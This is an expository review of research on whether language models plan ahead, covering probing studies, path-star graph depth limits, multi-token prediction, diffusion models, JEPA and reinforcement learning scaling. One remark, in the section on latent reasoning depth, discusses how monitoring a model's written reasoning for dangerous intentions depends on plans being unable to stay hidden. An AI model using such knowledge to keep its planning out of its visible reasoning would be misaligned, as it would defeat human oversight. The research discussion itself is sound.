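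The team then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-trained model solved. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma, a feature already favoured the "1" that would come eight tokens later and select the second element. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The method found planning in 13 of the tasks and only improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the rest.

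The base version of Gemma, which had only been pretrained, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures were unrelated to planning, the chance of all six falling among the planning tasks would be about 1.3 percent. The base model had planning features, but it sometimes planned for the wrong token. On a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it planned for both a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right formula. Pretraining had therefore already produced some planning, and instruction training seems to have improved the choice of target. However, the samples are small, and the test detects only plans for specific future tokens, so it would miss more abstract plans.

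### Knowing the answer before the reasoning ends

A model can choose a rhyme as soon as the first line ends, but it may have to work through a calculation before it has an answer to plan towards. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how early the answer appears in a model's activations while it writes its reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer, the coming tokens and the length of the reasoning from these activations.

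Parity was the clearest of the 12 tasks. The model works through a list of digits and reports whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the right answer in the specially trained model, with 50 percent being chance.

| Digits still to count | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 97% |
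| 0 | 99% |

The model had apparently worked out the last step in advance, but not the last two. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes could partly recover the answer from the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the model's answers when asked to respond without reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than the result of a hidden chain of steps.

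They conclude that the models have a short planning horizon, but the parity result supports only a narrower claim. Someone who starts counting coins plans to count them all without yet knowing the total. A probe could read the answer early only if the model had already calculated it internally, which is largely unnecessary when the model can write out the steps. The probes for length come closer to testing for a plan. They did well on parity and one other task, where the length of the input indicates the length of the reasoning, but were unreliable on most others. A probe can also miss information that the network stores in a form the probe cannot read.

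### How many steps fit before the first token

To find how much a model can work out without writing its steps, researchers have to stop it from writing them. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models path-star graphs and asked only for the first node on the path to the goal, which rules out the shortcut of following edges. They trained each model on paths of only one length and counted a length as solved if accuracy was reliably above guessing for at least one number of paths between two and ten. This criterion is generous, so the depths in the table are upper estimates of what the models do well.

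| Model and conditions | Longest path solved, in steps |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with solved examples in the prompt, no written reasoning | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned model, tested on longer paths than in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward steps | 20, the longest tested |

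The small transformer's success at three steps does not contradict the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because their shortest paths had four nodes after the centre, and at that length the small transformer and Qwen2.5-7B failed here too. Scale helped much more with the number of paths than with their length. Qwen2.5-7B handled ten paths of three nodes perfectly, while even the largest fine-tuned models failed on two paths of six, a graph of only 13 nodes.

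Several results suggest that the architecture is not the cause. Fine-tuned models could solve paths of up to eight steps after training on shorter ones, although models trained only on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose small transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. Transformers can therefore carry out much deeper searches than they learn from hard problems alone.

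The training gave no partial credit for a nearly complete trace, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about exponential search. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers would also give no partial credit if the model could not write its steps. The ceiling thus comes less from predicting tokens itself than from training on final answers and a narrow range of difficulty. When the training text spelled out the backward steps, models learned 20-step paths in 20 updates.

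GPT-5.4's result is less certain, because outsiders can't fine-tune it and a few examples in a prompt may not bring out everything it can do. In the other models, though, prompting and fine-tuning reached similar depths. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis find the ceiling somewhat reassuring for people who monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intentions, since a complicated plan would have to appear there. That inference depends on other tasks resembling star graphs, and real problems often offer shortcuts and familiar patterns that let a model get further in a single step.

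### Learning what actions do

Planning also requires knowledge of what each action changes, which LeCun says language-model agents lack. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tested whether a transformer can learn this from sequences of actions. STRIPS is a standard notation that lists the facts each action requires, makes true and makes false. The training data were 100,000 random action sequences from each of five small worlds, including Blocksworld and a sliding-tile puzzle. The model had to predict whether each action was possible at that point in the sequence.

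The right prediction depends on the most recent action that affected each required fact. A gripper is empty, for example, if the last relevant action put a block down, whatever happened earlier. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over many positions, so the team also tried "stick-breaking" attention, which favours the latest match:

weight(i, j) = S(i, j) · (1 − S(i, j+1)) · … · (1 − S(i, i−1))

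S(i, j) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action j is to action i. If any action between j and i has a score of 1, one of the factors is zero and j gets no weight.

Most training sequences had up to 50 actions, and the test sequences had up to 200. In Blocksworld, the transformer with stick-breaking attention judged every action correctly in 99.8 percent of the test sequences. A standard transformer that did equally well in training did so in only 23.7 percent. About a quarter of the test sequences were within the training lengths, so the standard model probably judged those correctly and made at least one error in nearly all the longer ones. In the maze world, where about half of the test sequences were within the training lengths, it scored 51 percent. Both models had the same objective and data, so in this case the architecture explains the failure.

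But even the standard transformer had learned the rules. The team asked it which facts held after each step of the short training sequences, and reconstructed the requirements and effects of every action from its answers. An ordinary planning program using these rules solved all the test problems in four worlds and 98 percent in the maze. Rules reconstructed from the standard transformer's answers on long sequences were almost useless.

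In these experiments the transformer supplied the rules and a separate program did the planning. The training data also labelled which actions were impossible, and included special tokens that stated which facts held at the start and tested them at the end. Ordinary text rarely records which actions would have failed, so a language model has to infer much of this from what people chose to write.

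## Changes of training method: other objectives and reinforcement learning

If the next-token objective holds models back, a model trained on a different objective with the same compute should do better. In small planning puzzles, predicting a second token could raise a model's score from chance level to perfect. Comparisons at scale are harder to interpret, because a new objective usually also changes how much compute training takes, and few groups can afford to train a large model twice.

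### Multi-token prediction at scale

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. Predicting n tokens at once takes n − 1 extra output layers, so the team removed the same number of layers from the rest of the network to keep the parameter counts equal. Compared with next-token models of the same size, the small multi-token models wrote worse programs and the large ones wrote better programs. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12 percent more problems than the next-token model on HumanEval and 17 percent more on MBPP, two tests of writing short programs.

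The team also varied n in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Tokens predicted at once | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens at once gave the best results on two of the tests and the worst on the third. After training on a trillion tokens, in four passes through the data, the four-token model scored 2.4 points higher than the next-token model on MBPP and about the same on HumanEval.

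The gain was much larger for models that read and wrote single bytes instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 percent. A token in this data averaged about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes covered about three tokens. Much of what a next-byte model learns is how to finish the current word, so the objective seems to matter when each prediction covers very little text.

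Multi-token training helped little or not at all on ordinary language. On six standard benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens did as well as the next-token model, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, two-token training clearly helped after 200 billion tokens, but the next-token model was ahead after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues also found that two-token training helped small models learn induction, or continuing a repeated sequence, but that this advantage disappeared by about 100 million parameters. Both results suggest that multi-token training can help models learn sooner what they would learn from next-token training anyway.

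DeepSeek tested the method on larger models before using it for DeepSeek-V3. It trained two pairs of models on identical data, adding to one model in each pair a module that predicted one more token, and discarded the module before testing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these scores, in percent except for the first row:

| Test | 15.7 billion parameters, next token | With second token | 228.7 billion parameters, next token | With second token |
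|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The smaller models trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 540 billion. Most scores rose while the next-token loss hardly moved, as one would expect if the second prediction improved a few important tokens. But the largest gain in the table, on HumanEval, amounts to only 15 of the test's 164 problems, and the score on MBPP, a similar test, rose by less than a point. In the same report, an unrelated change to how the large model distributes work among its parts raised the HumanEval score by 6.1 points. Chance may therefore account for a good part of the HumanEval gain.

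The comparison also holds the amount of data constant, but not the amount of computation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that it leaves out the extra training time. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, measured the extra computation for a 1.2-billion-parameter model with three additional predictions. Each training token took 10.28 billion operations instead of 8.16 billion, an increase of 26 percent. A developer could have used that computation to train on about a quarter more text instead.

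With equal data, predicting extra tokens helped little. Teoh trained models of four sizes on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Multi-token training gave lower average accuracy on eight benchmarks at the three smaller sizes and practically the same accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters (56.80 against 56.75 percent). *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, also found a higher average for next-token training in a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens.

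Teoh attributes part of the problem to noise. Let p be the probabilities the model gives for a token several places ahead, q the probabilities it gives for the same token once it has read everything before it, and x the actual token (1 for that token and 0 for all others). The training signal is proportional to p − x, which splits into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the early guess towards the model's own better-informed prediction. The second depends on which token the writer chose, which even a perfect model could not fully predict. In Teoh's models, the second part carried about 80 percent of the signal that reached the shared network, and its signal-to-noise ratio was about four times lower. Removing it raised average accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters to 57.31 percent. After further training on mathematics, the corrected model solved 49.7 percent of GSM8K,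 compared with 47.7 percent for the next-token model. These gains are modest, and they still require the additional 26 percent.

Many developers have nevertheless adopted multi-token prediction. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Developers could have adopted it for speed alone. The extra layers draft the next few tokens, and the main network checks the draft in one pass and keeps the part consistent with its own predictions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main network accepts the drafted second token 80 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The method's adoption is therefore weak evidence that next-token training had been holding these models back.

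### Filling in the blanks in any order

Diffusion language models depart further from next-token prediction. In the usual version, masked diffusion, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the hidden ones from everything still visible on both sides. If the share is t, the loss is

loss = −(1/t) · (sum of log P(hidden token | visible text))

averaged over values of t from 0 to 1. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats the process for the rest. Because it can fill several blanks in one pass, it can be fast. Open diffusion models report about 2.5 times the output speed of comparable autoregressive ones.

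The masked objective is harder to learn than next-token prediction. A model can fill in three words in six orders, and the masked loss averages over all of them, whereas a next-token model needs to learn only one. However, a model trained with the masked objective should be able to use a fact in either direction and to decide the end of a text before its beginning.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, LLaDA, on 2.3 trillion tokens. They compared it with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model trained on 15 trillion. LLaDA scored 65.9 percent on MMLU against LLaMA3's 65.4, and 70.7 against 53.1 on GSM8K. It did worse on BIG-Bench's hard tasks (49.8 against 57.6) and on MBPP (38.2 against 47.4). The researchers suspect that differences in training data explain both LLaDA's strengths and its weaknesses. In a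 better comparison, they trained autoregressive models on the same data as LLaDA, and the diffusion and autoregressive models performed about equally well on six tasks. That comparison used less than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and above 1 billion parameters the models differed slightly in size.

LLaDA was also evaluated on a version of the reversal test in which a model had to supply the next or previous line when given a line from a famous Chinese poem.

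| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA nearly closes the gap between forward and backward performance, as expected from its training objective. But it scores only 8 points higher than GPT-4o backwards and 34 points lower forwards, so the gap is smaller mostly because LLaDA does worse in the easier, forward direction. GPT-4o and Qwen had much more training, and nobody knows how often these poems appeared in each model's training data.

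LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 63.9 percent on eight benchmarks before fine-tuning, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Such small differences depend on the test conditions. The LLaDA paper quotes higher scores for the same Qwen model on the same eight benchmarks, averaging 69.6 percent, with more solved examples in the prompt for some of them. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 percent on a partly different set of tests, and Qwen averaged 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute much of that gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen had received, and say that their study is not a matched comparison. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters.

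### What diffusion costs

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison using about 1,700 smaller models, with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters and training budgets of up to 10^20 FLOP. The title refers to an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times the compute of next-token training to reach the same loss. That estimate averaged the loss over random token orders, but a diffusion model generating text chooses its order by confidence. Scoring the models by that order reduced the ratio in the new experiments from 17.8 to 12.8.

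Wang's team then tested block diffusion, which generates blocks of text from left to right and fills in the tokens within each block in any order. The table shows how much compute each design needs to match a next-token model. The last column covers a design in which one part of the network processes the finished text and another fills in the blanks.

| Tokens per block | Single network | Separate reading and writing parts |
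|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so the extra loss falls steadily as the objective gets closer to next-token prediction. This is strong evidence that left-to-right order makes ordinary text easier to learn. At 10^20 FLOP, the fitted curves give a loss of about 2.38 for next-token training and 2.78 for diffusion over the whole text. The diffusion curve is slightly steeper, but if both continued unchanged, they would meet only at around 10^37 FLOP, far beyond any feasible training run.

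A lower loss might not mean better reasoning, and the comparison gives less evidence about reasoning. The models ranked in the same order by average accuracy on eight benchmarks as by loss, with the next-token models first. But those benchmarks test reading, science facts and common sense, so they could have missed a planning advantage. Wang and colleagues also used a single random seed and gave every model the same learning rate, which they took from earlier work.

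Other kinds of noise might work better than masking. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained models of 25 to 570 million parameters and found that replacing tokens with random ones scaled slightly better than masking them. It suggests that such models could eventually overtake autoregressive training, but this projection relies on autoregressive scaling laws from other studies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 matched-budget comparison by Sahoo and colleagues in which random replacement needed 23 times the compute of next-token training.

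### When text is scarce

The comparison changes when developers run out of new text and have to repeat what they have. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that masked diffusion models consistently overtook autoregressive ones after enough passes through a limited collection. In one experiment, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on only 10 billion unique tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) similarly found that diffusion models moved ahead once compute passed a threshold.

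Masking is a plausible explanation. Each time a next-token model trains on a ten-token sentence, it predicts the same tokens from the same preceding tokens. A diffusion model can train on that sentence with any of 1,023 combinations of tokens masked, so each pass is partly a new task and the answers are harder to memorise.

If that is the explanation, the direction of prediction may be irrelevant. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly dropping tokens from the input. It reports that autoregressive models do as well or better when they train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Ni's team had also tried adding noise for autoregressive models, which helped but did not close the gap. The two teams disagree about how much of the gap regularisation can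 close, and the result probably depends on how carefully each team tuned it. Their disagreement is about how much a model can learn from a given amount of text, and neither study supports the idea that next-token models lack an ability that diffusion models have.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun's proposal changes both the objective and the data. In his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns an observation x, such as a few seconds of video, into a list of numbers that represents it. It does the same for what happens next, y. A predictor then has to get from the first list to the second, given an action a:

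loss = (distance between Predictor(Encoder(x), a) and Encoder(y))²

The model never has to predict pixels. If a car approaches a junction, the model's representation can record that the car will turn left or right and leave out the movement of the leaves on the trees. To act, the system would try out possible actions in the predictor and choose those that lead closest to a goal. An encoder that gives the same numbers for every input makes the loss zero but learns nothing, so training needs further terms or restrictions to prevent this collapse.

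To argue for video, LeCun compares the training text of a language model with what a small child sees. Thirty trillion tokens at about three bytes each come to 90 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, that gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as the largest models have read, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the same text. LeCun concludes that text alone cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

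The arithmetic is correct for those inputs, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text condenses what many people have found out. LeCun regards the repetition as an advantage, since a learner can only discover structure in data that has some. People blind from birth learn to reason and plan, which suggests that vision isn't essential, though they still learn from touch, sound and their own actions. Most importantly, the comparison is about the source of the data, not the training objective. A developer could cut video into tokens and train a model to predict the next one, and DeepSeek's latest pretraining already mixes images with text. LeCun separately claims that predicting every detail of a video wastes the model's capacity, but the byte count is irrelevant to that claim.

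The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is planning in LeCun's sense, because the system compares the predicted effects of different actions before it moves. But the plans were short and physical, so they are weak evidence about mathematics, programming or verbal argument, where language models have improved most. Critics such as Adam Brown can therefore reply that the alternative has yet to compete on the tasks that were supposed to expose the limits of language models.

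The closest experiment with text to LeCun's proposal is next-vector prediction, which trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It helped small models on path-star graphs but hardly changed a larger model's benchmark scores. Because the method keeps the next-token loss, it tests only part of that proposal.

### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning has changed the results of large models far more than any of these objectives, although the models still write one token after another. What changes is the quantity that training increases:

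expected reward = sum over all responses y of P(y | prompt) · R(y)

The reward R(y) might be 1 if a program verifies the final answer and 0 otherwise, so two different solutions can earn the same reward. The model trains on its own output, including its mistakes, which removes the mismatch created by teacher forcing.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, shows how this works in practice. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The method then calculates an advantage for each response:

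advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are all equal, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would get all eight wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time.

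The method also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one it started as. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal result of training is

P(y) after training ∝ P(y) in the reference model · e^(R(y)/β)

This formula reweights the model's responses. If β is 0.1, it multiplies the probability of every correct response relative to every wrong one by about 22,000. A model that was right 1 percent of the time would then be right 99.6 percent of the time, but one that was right once in a billion attempts would still almost always fail.

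### The base model's range

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether real training does more than this. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

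To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a test has equal numbers of easier and harder problems. The base model solves the easier ones 20 percent of the time and the harder ones 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier ones 80 percent of the time but no longer tries the method that sometimes worked on the harder ones.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
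|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

The trained model is almost four times as good in ordinary use, yet the base model can solve twice as many problems if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found that real base models can also overtake their trained versions when given more attempts. Models could often solve a narrower range of problems as training went on, and the base model could already produce the solutions that trained models wrote. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning, because the model learns from a stronger teacher's solutions as well as its own.

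When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k by luck. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Programming problems are safer evidence because a random program almost never passes their tests. A thousand attempts are also useful only to someone who can recognise the right one, so a rise in first-attempt accuracy from 10 to 40 percent is a large practical gain even if training has added no new knowledge.

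NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions, and occasionally reset the reference model so that the penalty would not keep the model close to its starting point. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to next-token pretraining alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes a similar claim for a training curriculum in which the problems get harder as the model improves.

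These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model trivially "already contains" any solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any pass@k test to detect. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the long problem 35 percent of the time, even though it could already do each step occasionally. Training only on the long problem would have failed because attempts would almost never have earned a reward. Whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends heavily on which problems it trains on and for how long, much as the mixture of easy and hard graphs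 determined whether small transformers learned to search.

Yue's result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over next-token prediction. If trained reasoning models mostly reuse solutions from the base model, then next-token pretraining had already taught those solutions, and its failing was to make them improbable. But it would also mean that reinforcement learning of the kind Yue tested can't supply what pretraining has left out altogether.

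### An S-curve for reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but the reward in reinforcement learning is usually a success rate that cannot exceed 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-curve, which they found much more stable than a power law:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When C is much larger than Cmid, the gap between the success rate and A is roughly (A − R0)·(Cmid/C)^B, so it shrinks as a power law in compute.

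Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, with 16 attempts at each, and excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run from the fit. The formula separates how fast a training recipe improves from how high its ceiling is. A short experiment can easily confuse the two, since one recipe can improve faster while another reaches a higher ceiling. Model size mattered most. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, a large model built from 16 expert networks needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model. That comparison leaves out the larger model's pretraining.

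Other researchers prefer to fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas and finds that both fit the measured range almost perfectly. In a hypothetical run that shows why, the success rate starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 70 percent, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours, and the straight line passes through the curve's midpoint with the same slope.

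| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| 100,000 | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.6% | 96.1% |

After a doubling of compute, the formulas differ by 0.2 points, too little for any experiment to detect. After a hundredfold increase, one predicts that the model has nearly stopped improving and the other that it has nearly solved the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found extrapolation reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in programming and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most groups can afford. Researchers therefore often have to infer the S-curve's ceiling from a curve that has not yet flattened, which leaves it open to the same doubt as the floor of the pretraining loss. Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to the model,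 training recipe and set of problems used to measure it.

### Score against thinking time

Models can also use more compute when answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published plots showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of thinking time. OpenAI also reported that, on the competition's 2024 problems, o1 scored 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent using the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent using a trained scoring program to select from 1,000 answers.

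Such a line can appear without the model getting better at anything. Suppose a test has four equally large groups of problems, and a model solves problems in these groups in 1 of 3, 1 of 30, 1 of 300 and 1 of 3,000 attempts, respectively. If a checker can recognise a right answer, the scores are as follows.

| Attempts | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | |
| 10 | 33% | 23 points |
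| 100 | 57% | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 81% | 24 points |
| 10,000 | 99% | 18 points |

Each tenfold increase makes another group of problems solvable, so the score climbs steadily and then levels off when few unsolved problems remain. The climb follows a straight line because of how the difficulty of the problems happens to be spread. On a test where most problems are about equally hard, the same model would produce a steep S-curve.

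A longer chain of thought can do more than repeated attempts, because later steps can build on earlier ones. It also has limits that the table doesn't show. A model may stop early, as the reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* did near the point where they failed, and without a checker it may settle on a wrong answer. Developers pay for training once, but users who want the higher score have to pay for the extra thinking on every question.
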